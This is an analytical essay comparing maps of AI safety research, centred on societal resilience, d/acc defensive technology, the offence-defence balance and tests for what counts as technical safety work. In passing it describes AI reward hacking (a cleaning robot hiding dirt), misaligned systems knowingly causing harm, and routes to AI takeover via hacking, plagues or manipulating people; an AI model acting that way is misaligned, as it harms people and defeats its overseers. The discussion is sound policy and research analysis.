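The first question concerns the technology's overall effect, given who is likely to use it. The third identifies technologies that have a good effect only because defenders got them first. It comes from Buterin's aim of building technology that keeps people safe without assuming that good people, or good AIs, are in charge. It is stricter than asking whether a measure would still work if everyone had the same AI capabilities, because it covers the case where attackers have the defensive tool too.

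The second question is political. Buterin argues that central authorities are often a source of risk themselves, and he criticises the World Health Organization for taking years to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air. In 2002, Bostrom listed surveillance among the technologies most worth promoting, partly because it makes rules easier to enforce. Nielsen expects surveillance to increase risk by default. The dispute is largely about whether people can trust those who run surveillance systems, so measuring the systems' accuracy will not settle it.

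A measure that depends on a central authority can still be adaptation, so a mapmaker can record this dependence without using it to exclude anything.

### Why the balance changes with scale

The offence-defence balance is the relative advantage of attackers and defenders in a domain. It may shift as both sides invest more, though people sometimes treat it as fixed, for example when they say that cybersecurity favours attackers. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe found that, in simple models of ground invasions and software attacks, more investment by both sides favours attackers when investment is low and defenders when it is high.

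A simpler example with invented figures shows how this can happen. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender search for them with equally good tools. Each side has the same chance, *p*, of finding any given flaw, independently of the other. The defender fixes every flaw it finds before the attacker strikes. The attacker then finds 100*p* flaws, and a share of 1 − *p* of those are still open:

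usable flaws = 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*)

| Chance of finding each flaw | Found by attacker | Of these, already fixed | Usable by attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 90% | 90 | 81 | 9 |
| 99% | 99 | 98 | 1 |

If an attacker and a defender independently search a program with 100 flaws using the same tool, the attacker can exploit the flaws it finds that the defender misses. A tool that finds 10% of flaws leaves the attacker with nine of these on average. Improving it to 50% helps the attacker, because the number rises to 25. Further improvement to 99% helps the defender, because the number falls to about one. However, an attacker may need only one flaw, so nine may be almost as bad as 25. In that case, most of the benefit to the defender comes when the search is nearly complete.

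The result also depends on how many flaws the defender fixes. If it fixes only half of those it finds, the number of usable flaws keeps rising, from about 10 in the first row to about 50 in the last, and better search tools keep helping the attacker. In real software, programmers also introduce new flaws while they fix old ones.

### Testing four technologies

For **vulnerability-finding AI**, the technology in the example above, the answers to the first and third questions depend on how thoroughly defenders search and how quickly they make repairs. It can work without a central authority, because a small software team can run an open-weight model on its own code. In Project Glasswing, by contrast, Anthropic chose which defenders would get its model first.

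Formal verification, another tool that Buterin recommends, has a clearer claim to be defensive. It uses mathematical proof to show that a program does what its specification requires. A proof rules out whole classes of flaws, so an attacker with the same proof software finds no flaws of those kinds to exploit. However, the specification itself may be wrong or incomplete.

In **DNA-synthesis screening**, companies that make DNA to order compare each request with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Buterin wrote in 2023 that someone could design a sequence, send it to a laboratory and have it shipped within five days, so the supplier is a natural place for a check. The screening software is of little use to an attacker, although it could help them find altered sequences that pass the screening.

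Screening works less well without a central authority. An attacker can look for a supplier that doesn't check its customers, so nearly all suppliers have to take part. That probably requires laws, and someone has to maintain the list of dangerous sequences. This reliance on a central authority counts against screening under d/acc, but much less under Bostrom's original principle.

In one kind of **content provenance**, a camera attaches a signed record to each photograph. This helps honest publishers more than forgers, as long as audiences look at the record. But forgers can buy the same cameras. If a forger photographs a screen showing a fake image, the record will correctly state that a camera took the picture.

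Somebody also has to decide which cameras' signatures to trust. Worse, a record that reassures voters in one country might help police in another identify a protester who filmed them. Zero-knowledge proofs, a kind of cryptography that Buterin promotes, may help because they let someone prove a statement without revealing anything else. For example, a person can prove that they are a citizen of a country without revealing which citizen they are. In principle, a photographer could likewise prove that a trusted camera took a picture without identifying the camera.

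**Air filtration** is the easiest technology to classify as defensive. Building owners can install filters without anyone's permission, and filters are of little use to an attacker. The 2025 essay imagines a pandemic in 2042 in which filters have already cut transmission so much that a modest response is enough. Sixty per cent of people wear masks when an air tester detects the virus and stay at home if they are infected, and the outbreak dies out. The story illustrates how the measures would work together, but because it is fiction, it is not evidence of how much filters reduce infection.

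The table below combines the three questions with Bernardi and colleagues' categories. A defensive technology can fall outside their "defence" category. DNA screening, for example, counts as avoidance.

| Technology | Where it acts | Helps defenders more? | Works without a central authority? | Still helps if attackers have it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability-finding AI | Defence, once someone fixes the flaw | Depends on repair | Yes, with open models | Only if search and repair are thorough |
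| DNA-synthesis screening | Avoidance | Yes | Partly | Mostly |
| Content provenance | Defence | Yes, if people check it | Partly | Partly |
| Air filtration | Defence or remedy | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Air filtration has two entries because its category depends on where the filter is. If someone releases an airborne pathogen in a station, the initial harm is the infection of people there. Filters in the station are a defence because they reduce those first infections, while filters in schools and offices elsewhere are a remedy because they slow the epidemic that follows.

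Sorting by technology also leaves gaps, because some forms of adaptation, such as insurance, prison sentences and retraining schemes, are not technologies. An outermost layer drawn from d/acc reading lists will contain many filters and proofs but few courts or welfare offices. It is safer to build the layer from threat models and then use the three questions to examine the technologies in it.

### When a tool changes sides

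Nielsen doubts that "defensive" is a clear enough category to guide funding. He has heard well-informed people call brain-computer interfaces, which link a brain directly to a machine, obviously defensive because they might help humans keep up with AI. Others call them obviously offensive because a company or government might use them to control people.

Nielsen's military examples are harder to dismiss. When President Ronald Reagan proposed a shield against long-range missiles in the 1980s, many analysts objected that a country safe from retaliation would be more willing to strike first. Conversely, nuclear missiles kept for retaliation can devastate a country but exist to deter attacks. Even a vaccine can help an aggressor who withholds it from the other side, although Nielsen thinks vaccines are clearly defensive on balance.

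In each case the hardware stays the same, and whether it counts as defensive depends on who has it and what they plan to do. AI tools are similar. A program that writes convincing fake phishing emails for staff training can also write real ones, and a forger can use a detector of AI-generated text to find drafts that will pass.

Buterin replies that "freedom" has ambiguous cases too, and people don't abandon the idea because of them. This is a fair defence of d/acc as a philosophy, but it is little help to a grant-maker who has to accept or reject an ambiguous project. Nielsen's advice is more practical. He wants people with different backgrounds to evaluate such work independently and regularly, and he suggests studying which past technologies had surprising consequences.

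He also accepts that the effects of existing technologies are often fairly clear. For example, flame-retardant building materials and better aircraft safety engineering reduce risk. Predicting the long-run effects of a new technology is harder. A mapmaker classifying tools already in use therefore has an easier job than a funder choosing what to invent, and can reduce the remaining error by dating each classification and revisiting it.

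*Beyond Defensive Technology* raises the possibility of technologies that work only when used for defence. For example, a vulnerability finder could refuse to scan code without the owner's permission. That would work for a service that a company runs on its own computers, but users of an open-weight model could remove the restriction. The restriction is also capability-modifying, so it falls outside the outermost layer.

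### Does faster defence mean faster AI?

Some defences depend on the technology that makes them necessary. If the best way to find software flaws is a frontier AI model, people who want better security have a reason to build better models. Bostrom's 2002 paper applied similar reasoning to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. It listed superintelligence among the technologies especially worth promoting because it could shorten the dangerous period between the arrival of destructive nanotechnology and the development of adequate defences against it.

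Nielsen points out that this holds only if superintelligence helps defenders more than attackers. If it helps attackers more, the dangerous period gets worse. He suspects few people today would count work on superintelligence as defensive, but he finds it at least plausible that defenders will eventually need it. Whether a technology seems defensive may depend on which danger people are worried about at the time.

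Much of the outermost layer avoids this problem because air filters, DNA screening and backup generators need no frontier model, and defenders can use existing AI models. When a project does need a new model, a mapmaker can treat it like Project Glasswing and count only the repairs as adaptation. That keeps the map accurate, but a funder can't use it to judge whether the project will do more good than harm.

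Buterin says the most compelling criticism of his first essay is that there may be no time to build all these defences. According to this criticism, AI that matches humans could be three years away and superintelligence another three, so governments must also slow AI down. Earlier cases of people using technology to repair damage it had caused, such as the recovery of the ozone layer, are not very reassuring here, because those problems lasted for years without wiping anyone out, which gave people time to respond.

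In *d/acc*, Buterin accepts part of the criticism. He suggests legal liability, including for the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks, to push them to secure it. If that were not enough, he would support a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. One version would require industrial AI chips to get weekly approval from three international bodies. The approvals would cover every chip or none, so no government could exempt its own military.

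This proposal would fail Buterin's own test of working without a central authority, although he designed it to spread control across several bodies. It is also capability-modifying. He regards both measures as stopgaps because he thinks a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do now. *d/acc* proposes using the time gained to develop defensive technology, because an AI takeover would probably involve hacking computers, releasing a plague or manipulating people. But a superintelligent system might find another way to take over, and defences designed by humans might not stop it.

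### Where attackers may stay ahead

Garfinkel and Dafoe's result does not guarantee that every domain will eventually favour defenders, and some may favour attackers however much both sides spend. Buterin argued in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that this need not be a disaster, because strength in some domains can compensate for weakness in others. For example, cannons could destroy castles, but it is unclear whether warfare as a whole favours attackers more than it did a thousand years ago.

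Compensation works best when the domains protect the same thing. An army that loses its castles can dig trenches, but secure computers don't help people who have inhaled a pathogen. Within biology, defenders can act at several points. Designing a new virus may always be easier than designing a treatment for it, but the virus has to reach someone's lungs, and filters and masks can make that difficult.

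Bostrom described a case with no such second chance, in which anyone can build a destructive self-replicating machine and nobody can yet build a reliable defence. He concluded that the only option would be to keep the technology from spreading until countermeasures were ready, by force if persuasion failed. Whether or not he was right about force, societal resilience work can prepare defences against such a threat, but until they exist, protection has to come from capability-modifying interventions.

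## Where existing maps of AI safety research stop

Maps of AI safety research generally cover the capability-modifying interventions that people would have to rely on in Bostrom's scenario. They differ much more in how much societal adaptation they cover. Some include none, some mention a few defences at the end, and some give societal resilience its own area.

Readers can roughly compare maps of AI safety research by how far each follows the path from capability to harm. A map's edge is the last step on that path for which it lists any work. An agenda that covers only how engineers train a system stops at development, while one that includes vaccine stockpiles reaches the final impact. Where the edge falls usually depends on who drew the map and for which readers, so it makes sense to read a map's statement of scope before judging what it leaves out.

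### Agendas for machine-learning researchers

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists five practical research problems about accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from the poor design of real-world AI systems. It illustrates the problems with a household cleaning robot.

If a cleaning robot is rewarded only for clean floors, it may smash a vase to reach the dirt faster, which is a harmful side effect. It may also push the dirt under a rug, which is reward hacking, or scoring well without doing what people wanted. The owner can't inspect every room all day, so engineers need ways to train the robot with little supervision. The robot should explore safely, so it shouldn't try a wet mop on an electrical socket. It should also cope with distributional shift, meaning surroundings unlike those it trained in, such as an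 office instead of a factory.

All of these problems concern how engineers design and train the system, so the map has no outermost layer. This is largely because the definition of an accident is limited to harm from poor design. When a fraudster gets a model to write a convincing email, the harm doesn't come from poor design, so the map leaves out criminals and the people who defend against them. Adaptation could still help with accidents, since a fuse limits the damage if the robot puts a wet mop in a socket. But Amodei and colleagues wanted problems for machine-learning researchers, and installing fuses isn't machine-learning work.

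Two of the same researchers, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, also worked on a wider map five years later, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021). It divides machine learning (ML) safety into four areas. Robustness means withstanding unusual events and attacks, monitoring means spotting malicious use and unexpected behaviour, and alignment means building models that pursue human values. Systemic safety, which an early version of the paper called external safety, uses ML to address broader risks to how people handle ML systems, with cyberattacks as the main example. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes this as a wider idea of safety than the 2016 one because it includes monitoring and systemic effects.

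Systemic safety only partly overlaps with societal resilience, the outermost layer. Hendrycks and colleagues define ML safety research as machine-learning research that aims to make the adoption of machine learning more beneficial. Their map therefore excludes measures such as hospital backup generators, even though these could save lives in an AI-assisted attack on the power grid. Their short description of systemic safety also concerns risks to how ML systems are handled, whereas the outermost layer mostly protects everyone else from what people do with those systems.

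A later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many readers work on risks to humanity's survival, fills in the area. Hendrycks and a co-author put three topics under systemic safety:

- **Cyberdefence** uses machine learning to detect malware and intruders. It leaves out automated tools for testing systems by attacking them, because attackers could reuse these.
- **Better decisions by political leaders** covers tools such as forecasts of geopolitical events, which could help in a crisis like the one over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962.
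- **Cooperative AI** aims at systems that work well with people and with each other, partly so that a group of them could restrain one that seeks power.

Only some of this is societal adaptation. A malware detector is a defence because it still protects a company when attackers have the same AI models. Forecasts add to a society's capacity to adapt by helping it see threats coming. Within cooperative AI, training a model to be cooperative is capability-modifying because it changes the model, but a reputation system that helps people decide which AI agents to trust would count as adaptation.

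Some adaptation also appears elsewhere on the 2021 map. In the monitoring area, Hendrycks and colleagues ask for better detectors of intrusions, malware and biological hazards, which a company or public health agency could use without working on any AI model. Using systemic safety as the outermost layer would therefore include some work that doesn't belong there and miss some that does.

One of the objections in the forum post, which its authors don't necessarily share, is that protecting particular models from theft may be necessary, but better security in general isn't useful. Anyone who accepts that objection has a reason to end the map at the developer's own computers.

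### Maps centred on developers and their models

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, proposes a way to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) without causing severe harm, which it defines as harm serious enough to significantly damage humanity. It defines AGI as a system at least as good as the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

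They distinguish four kinds of risk. In misuse, a user deliberately causes harm with a system against its developer's wishes. In misalignment, the system itself knowingly causes harm its developer didn't intend. Mistakes are harms the system causes without realising it. Structural risks come from the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems when no single one is at fault.

The paper concentrates on misuse and misalignment. The researchers leave out mistakes because they expect ordinary safety engineering to make severe harm from them much less likely. They leave out structural risks because these often call for new norms or institutions, which a developer is badly placed to provide.

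That second exclusion removes a large part of the outermost layer. In Bernardi and colleagues' example of automated decisions, every organisation is under pressure to automate, so one developer could improve its own model and change very little. The paper's scheme has no place for protections against this kind of harm, such as a rule that humans must approve important decisions.

Only part of the societal resilience layer remains, at the end of the measures against misuse. These measures begin with training models to refuse harmful requests, monitoring their use, restricting access and securing the weights. They end with "societal readiness mitigations", which use AI to strengthen society's defences, for example by quickly patching flaws in critical infrastructure. The aim is that attackers who get hold of a dangerous capability still can't cause severe harm. This is very close to the definition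 of societal adaptation, but it covers only defences that use AI.

This category has a small role in the paper. It gets two sentences in the long summary and is missing from the overview of the strategy against misuse, which covers only security for the weights and safeguards in training and deployment. The paper also discusses it only under misuse, although a well-patched power grid would be just as hard for a misaligned AI to break into.

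The researchers find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, so they prefer measures that engineers can quickly apply to the way companies build models now, which excludes work such as securing every water company in a country. They also say that technical work needs effective governance to complement it. This makes the narrow scope reasonable for a developer's plan, but a funder who treated the plan as a map of the whole field would see almost nothing to fund outside AI companies.

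The paper's narrow boundary leaves a gap in its own reasoning. A developer can argue that its model is safe from misuse by showing that the model lacks the dangerous capability, or that testers who attacked the safeguards found them strong enough. These attacks measure how hard it is to get at the capability, and the researchers say that relating this to overall risk needs more research. Part of the missing information is outside the company, since the same leak of hacking skills would do less damage in a country that patches its software within days than in one that takes a year.

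*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) covers many organisations rather than one company's plan. It is the third in a yearly series that helps people look up current work and new researchers find their way around. Its compilers say they are not specialists in most of the topics and spent only about two hours on each entry. They collected about 800 links by going through alignment preprints, all posts on the Alignment Forum (a discussion site for researchers) and a year of Twitter posts.

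This way of collecting work affects where the map ends. A paper on screening DNA orders or restarting a power grid has little reason to use the word "alignment", so a search for that word will probably miss it. The compilers also added many links by hand, so the search alone did not determine what the map covers. But the review's title limits it to technical AI safety, and the people who write on the Alignment Forum mostly study AI systems.

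None of the sections the compilers added in 2025 covers societal resilience. The new sections include ones on AI companies, systems with several AI agents, training data, and the documents in which developers set out how a model should behave. Evaluations of AI models had grown so much that they became a top-level category.

*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* comes closest to the outermost layer in its coverage of evaluations, which include tests of whether a model has dangerous knowledge about biological and chemical weapons. A government can learn from such a test that it has a problem to prepare for, but the map has no matching entry for the preparations, such as checks by DNA suppliers or stocks of protective equipment. They were outside the review's scope, but a reader could easily conclude that nobody is working on them.

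### Maps that start from harm in society

Some maps come from people who worry first about what AI does once it is in use. The International AI Safety Report 2026 belongs in this group, although it is not a research agenda. Its chapter on managing risk covers developers' practices, then technical safeguards, then open-weight models, and ends with section 3.5, on building societal resilience.

The main table in that section has rows for biological and chemical attacks, cyberattacks, synthetic media and manipulation, and measures that help against many risks, and its columns run from resisting a shock to adapting afterwards. Quarantines and contact tracing, for instance, help a society absorb a biological attack, and stockpiles of vaccines and antibiotics help it recover. Against a cyberattack, an organisation can isolate the infected part of its network and later restore its data from offline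 backups without paying a ransom.

The examples come from risks that existed before AI, and most of them need no AI research. The 2021 agenda, by contrast, includes only machine learning. This map extends to the impact of a harm, but also back towards the developer, since one of its measures for resisting shocks is an external audit before a model's release. On a map organized by the stages of a system's life, that audit would fall under risk assessment.

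The section also discusses how governments could pay for resilience or push others to build it. The options include tax credits, liability rules and advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product if someone develops it. These policy tools make sense for readers in government, but they aren't research topics and don't belong on a map of research.

The section is also broad because failures in one sector spread to others. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights still ran late because road and rail delays kept airline staff from reaching work. A map with separate entries for airports and railways could show both as well covered but omit the connection between them.

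The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, has a societal resilience research programme with its own team. According to AISI's *Navigating the uncharted*, the team's job is to monitor how people use frontier AI in different settings and assess the risks for the government. The team also develops policy proposals and safeguards for regulators, researchers and user communities as well as AI companies.

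AISI chose risks that current or near-term systems make possible, that could cause serious harm, and that the team thinks it can track and reduce. It began with four:

- **Critical overreliance:** operators of energy grids, supply chains or telecommunications depend on AI so heavily that an error could cause widespread failures.
- **Emotional dependence:** people, especially the young and vulnerable, become unhealthily attached to human-like AI companions and open to manipulation.
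- **Fraud and crime:** criminals use AI to run more convincing scams, faster and on a larger scale.
- **Financial instability:** interconnected AI agents make markets more volatile and could contribute to a crash.

Only the third of these necessarily involves a criminal. The list omits biological attacks, which have their own row in the International AI Safety Report's table, and attacks on infrastructure by hackers who use AI as a weapon. AISI does mention attacks that exploit weaknesses in AI systems that operators already use. Two maps can therefore both have an area called societal resilience but have little in common there besides fraud.

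The team first maps where people use AI, then measures who is most vulnerable, builds systems to monitor the risks, and finally tests possible solutions. Most of this work adds to a society's capacity to adapt but does not reduce harm by itself. Much of it is ecosystem monitoring, the study of how people use AI and with what effects. Doing this research before testing solutions is sensible for harms as new as attachment to a chatbot, because nobody can choose a remedy without knowing how common the problem is.

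Some solutions that AISI tests might fall outside the outermost layer, despite the programme's name. For example, a company that made its AI companion less human-like to prevent dependence would be changing the product, which is capability-modifying. Teaching pupils to notice when they are becoming dependent would be a defence, because it would help them whichever companion they used.

Course syllabuses also map the field, though they don't need to cover every kind of work. BlueDot's *Unit 4* assigns only 30 minutes of reading on the layer about withstanding dangerous AI actions. The required text is Buterin's *d/acc*, so students who skip the optional readings will see this layer mainly as a question of which technologies to build.

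Besides the works on adaptation and on the order in which technologies arrive, BlueDot's optional readings include a paper on whether the US federal government can detect and respond to national security threats from AI. They also include *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series on how powerful institutions might lose their reasons to invest in ordinary people once AI can do those people's work. Emergency planning and the distribution of economic power are both far from machine-learning research, and neither would pass the 2021 agenda's test for inclusion.

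### How the Singapore Consensus moved its edge

The Singapore Consensus is a rare example of a map that was revised within about a year. In the May 2025 version, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* covered societal resilience in a single paragraph, subsection 3.3, the last and shortest part of its control area. It called for research on protecting economic, biological and information security infrastructure, on how institutions could adapt to AI systems that act on their own, and on coordination after accidents or misuse.

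In July 2026, Bengio and colleagues made societal resilience the fourth of four areas, with three subsections over several pages. A good part of the growth over the preceding fourteen months is relabelling, so comparing only the headings would overstate the change.

The clearest example is the subsection on ecosystem monitoring, which was already a full subsection of the control area in 2025 and moved to the new area in 2026. Five of its six current topics were already in the control area in 2025: monitoring computing hardware, monitoring users, tracking how people use AI, tracing the origin of content, and tracing the origin of models. The sixth, awareness of how AI companies use their own models internally, had no counterpart there.

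Incident response, which had its own paragraph among the conventional ways to intervene in AI systems, also moved to the resilience area. Checks on the identity of AI agents moved from ecosystem monitoring to a new subsection on infrastructure and institutions for agents.

A sentence left over from the 2025 introduction also hints at the move. Both editions say that the areas where rival companies and countries could usefully cooperate span sections 1 to 3, which were the entire map in 2025. In 2026 the sentence omits section 4, even though Bengio and colleagues put shared incident reporting there and describe it as an area of mutual interest.

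Some of the growth is new content. AI literacy, or the public's ability to recognise scams and fakes, is a new goal. Institutional recovery is another, since the earlier paragraph mentioned recovery only as something that people responding to an AI incident would have to coordinate. The new edition also discusses markets, reputation systems and ways to settle disputes among AI agents, while the 2025 edition had a single sentence on adapting institutions to autonomous AI.

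The contents changed between editions, but the scope statement hardly did. Both editions limit their scope to technical AI safety research that makes AI more trustworthy, and exclude AI policy research. AI literacy fits this scope poorly, because teaching people to recognise scams makes them harder to fool without making the AI that wrote the scams more trustworthy. Bengio and colleagues accurately call resilience inherently interdisciplinary, but they don't explain how that fits with a technical scope.

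Internal use of AI is an odd fit for a different reason. The concern is that companies use their most capable models before release, without outside oversight, to do research and even to check the safety of other models. A capability used this way has not spread beyond its developer. The topic suits an area about what outsiders need to know, and Bengio and colleagues seem to see it that way, since they want outside authorities to have secure ways to see what happens inside companies. On a map whose outermost layer begins after a capability has spread, internal use would go with the work on developers.

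Anyone using the two editions to show a trend should therefore match them topic by topic. In a count of projects by heading, the resilience total would jump in 2026 even if no researcher had started anything new, and the control total would drop.

### The maps side by side

The last column of the table shows whether each area fits the definition of societal adaptation. "Partly" means that the area includes some adaptation but leaves out large parts of the layer or mixes in other work.

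| Map | Stated purpose and scope | Last or closest area | What that area holds | Outermost layer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Practical research problems about accidents in machine learning | Undesirable behaviour during learning | Safe exploration and distributional shift | No |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021 | Machine-learning research that makes adoption more beneficial | Systemic safety | Machine learning against broader risks such as cyberattacks | Partly |
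| *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, 2025 | A developer's technical approach to severe harm from misuse and misalignment | Societal readiness, within misuse | AI that strengthens defences, such as rapid patching | Partly, in brief |
| *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* | A yearly guide to technical AI safety | Evaluations | Tests of models' capabilities and behaviour | No |
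| *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, 2025 | Priorities for technical research, without policy research | Subsection 3.3, within control | One paragraph on infrastructure, institutions and incidents | Partly, in brief |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | A scientific assessment for policymakers | Section 3.5, societal resilience | Measures to resist, absorb, recover and adapt, plus incentives and funding | Yes, with some additions |
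| Bengio and colleagues, Singapore, 2026 | Priorities for technical research, without policy research | Societal resilience, the fourth area | Ecosystem monitoring, incident response, AI literacy, institutional recovery, agent infrastructure | Yes, with some additions |
| AISI, undated | Evidence for the UK government on AI in use | The whole resilience programme | Overreliance, emotional dependence, fraud, financial instability | Partly |
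| BlueDot, undated | Teaching defence in depth | Layer 3, withstanding dangerous AI actions | Readings on defensive technology, adaptation, emergency planning and economic power | Yes, as an introduction |

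## Testing whether resilience work belongs in a map of technical research

Anyone who limits a map to technical research still has to decide what "technical" means. Bengio and colleagues included AI literacy in the 2026 Singapore Consensus, but another team could adopt the same scope and leave it out.

People have at least four reasons for thinking a project belongs on such a map: it concerns an AI system, it takes technical research, it is meant to reduce harm from AI, or nobody else would do it. These reasons often conflict, so it helps to test for each one separately.

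### Four tests

1. **Object:** does the work study or change an AI system?
2. **Method:** does it need technical research, meaning new results in computing, engineering or a laboratory science?
3. **Purpose:** do people do it to reduce harm from AI?
4. **Additionality:** would it go undone if everyone concerned with AI safety ignored it?

The object test is the easiest to apply, because anyone can see from a paper's experiments what the researchers studied. It also suits the usual readers of technical maps, who mostly know how to train and examine models. But it leaves out work on whatever attackers use AI against. It would include a study of how well a model finds flaws in a bank's software but exclude a project to fix those flaws.

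The method test limits a map to problems that research can solve, and some problems in the outermost layer have other bottlenecks. For marks and labels on AI-generated content, Bengio and colleagues think the largest barrier is getting companies to agree on standards and build them into their products, and more research on watermarks won't do much about that. But "technical" easily comes to mean whatever computer scientists do. A controlled trial of lessons on spotting scams fails this test, though it can be as demanding as a machine-learning experiment.

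The purpose test follows the ordinary meaning of safety, and *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) defends a version of it as the best definition of the field. But whether work passes the test depends on people's stated intentions. If two hospitals bought the same generator and only one manager mentioned AI in the budget request, only that manager's purchase would pass.

Additionality matters most to funders, since a grant for work that would happen anyway achieves little. It is also the hardest criterion to judge, and the answer changes over time. A topic that fails this year because another field pays for it could pass next year if that field loses its budget.

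### Ten items

In the table, "yes" always counts in favour of including an item. The answers are judgements, and the reasons for the less obvious ones follow.

| Item | Object | Method | Purpose | Additionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted patching | No | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| DNA-synthesis screening | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Watermark detection | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent identifiers | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
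| Incident databases | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Usage measurement | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Hardware verification | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI literacy campaigns | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| Compensation schemes | No | No | Partly | No |
| Research on overseeing stronger AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |

**AI-assisted patching** uses AI as a tool to repair what is usually ordinary software. Programmers fixed flaws long before AI could find them, so much of this work would continue without AI. The volume is new, though. Bengio and colleagues report that recent models raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000%, and few maintainers can have planned for that.

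**DNA-synthesis screening** protects against attackers whether or not they used AI, and biosecurity specialists have their own reasons to want it. It gets a "no" for additionality because another field already treats screening as its job, though that job may not be finished. Screening requires research to recognise altered sequences, but not to persuade every supplier to take part.

A **watermark** detector looks for a pattern that an AI system has put into its output, such as a slight preference for certain words. Nobody needed to look for such patterns before these systems existed.

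**Agent identifiers** are credentials that show which AI agent is acting. They help investigators trace harm, and businesses also need them to know whom they are dealing with. According to Bengio and colleagues, industry has agreed more on identity than on any other part of agent infrastructure. Compliance is less consistent, and some popular agents ignore robots.txt, the file that lists the pages a website's owner wants automated programs to leave alone.

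Incident databases mostly depend on companies reporting what went wrong, as competing aircraft makers do when they pool accident data. Measuring how people use AI requires more research, because analysts have to learn from conversations with AI without compromising people's privacy. Economists want the same data to study jobs.

**Hardware verification** means building tools into chips that produce trustworthy evidence of who is running what, and how much. Engineers change the chip, not the AI system, though the evidence is about the system. Hardware verification does very well on the four tests but may not count as societal adaptation, because it is capability-modifying if governments use the evidence to enforce a limit on training. The tests help decide whether an item belongs on a technical map, but a mapmaker still has to work out which layer it goes in.

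**Compensation schemes** are hard to classify by purpose. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think proposals for accountability aim mainly at justice for people whom AI has harmed, even if they also reduce harm. A court payment to the victim of a biased algorithm fits that description, but income support for workers who have lost their jobs fits it less well because it prevents further damage.

**Research on overseeing stronger AI** gets only "partly" for additionality because developers also need such methods to train better products.

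Watermark detection is the only item that passes every test. DNA screening and compensation schemes pass none outright, and the other seven pass some but not others. Five items pass the object test and five pass the purpose test, but only three pass both: watermark detection, incident databases and research on overseeing stronger AI. Three items pass the additionality test.

Some of these answers are debatable. For example, a mapmaker who thinks the main difficulty in DNA screening is recognising altered sequences could reasonably give it a "yes" for method. The tests measure how well an item fits the map rather than how much good it does, and DNA screening may well save more lives than watermark detection.

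### What "AI safety" covers

On the narrow view, "AI safety" should refer only to making AI systems themselves safe. Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote a definition of this kind from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, which describes AI safety as machine-learning research into why systems behave in unintended ways and how to make them reliable. A narrow term makes it clear to students what to learn. "Vehicle safety" is similarly narrow, covering brakes and airbags but leaving guard rails to "road safety".

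A narrow map also keeps attention on developers. According to Bengio and colleagues, researchers had known for years how to mitigate some of the past year's prominent AI incidents, but market incentives alone were not enough to make companies act. If society's defences count as AI safety, a company could point to its donations to scam awareness when people ask why its model still helps scammers. That is a good reason for a map to show who is responsible for each measure, but a weaker reason to remove the measures that others are responsible for. Readers who doubt that the resilience layer would stop a misaligned AI can give it less weight without deleting it.

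In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue for a broader field. They worry that treating AI safety as the prevention of human extinction shuts out researchers with other motives, misleads the public, and makes people who doubt the extinction forecasts resist safety measures. To see what the field contains, they searched two databases for papers up to November 2023 and followed references from 11 influential works. They kept 383 of 2,783 candidates. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data rather than speculation about superintelligence.

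Their review would leave out most of the outermost layer, even though they might seem likely to support it. They excluded a paper if it did not focus mainly on AI, if it did not cite a need for safe AI algorithms as a motivation, or if its findings applied only to one narrow use. Of the ten items, the focus rule would remove DNA screening and compensation schemes. The motivation rule would probably remove watermark detection, literacy campaigns and hardware verification, which people pursue for reasons other than safer algorithms. Only research on overseeing stronger AI would clearly meet all three criteria.

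Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh wrote these rules to select papers for a review, so it would be unfair to read them as a definition. Still, the rules show that someone can take a broad view of which harms matter and a narrow view of where to intervene. Most of the public argument over AI safety is about which harms matter, and a mapmaker can take the broad side in it without deciding whether societal resilience belongs on the map as the outermost layer.

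Work on sociotechnical safety comes closer, because it studies how AI systems fit into the organisations and societies that use them. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh list its implications for the field as an open question. Harding and Kirk-Giannini already count it as part of the field, giving audits of AI systems and many governance proposals as examples.

#### The argument from definition

Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose the Safety Conception, under which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. This excludes some research on AI ethics, such as work on whether a powerful institution is legitimate or on how AI could enable new forms of political representation, since neither is mainly about harm. They compare their conception with two rivals, the Catastrophic Conception, which is limited mainly to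 catastrophic harm from future systems, and the Engineering Conception, which is limited to work that uses the methods of safety engineering.

They ask which concept of AI safety people ought to have, and judge each candidate by whether it explains what unites the field's central research and whether using it would help reduce harm.

Their best example of unity is that a language model produces hate speech and bomb-making instructions for the same reason, since both were in its training text. A line between everyday and catastrophic harm would split a single research problem. The Engineering Conception has a different gap, since it would exclude theoretical work on whether intelligent agents tend to seek power.

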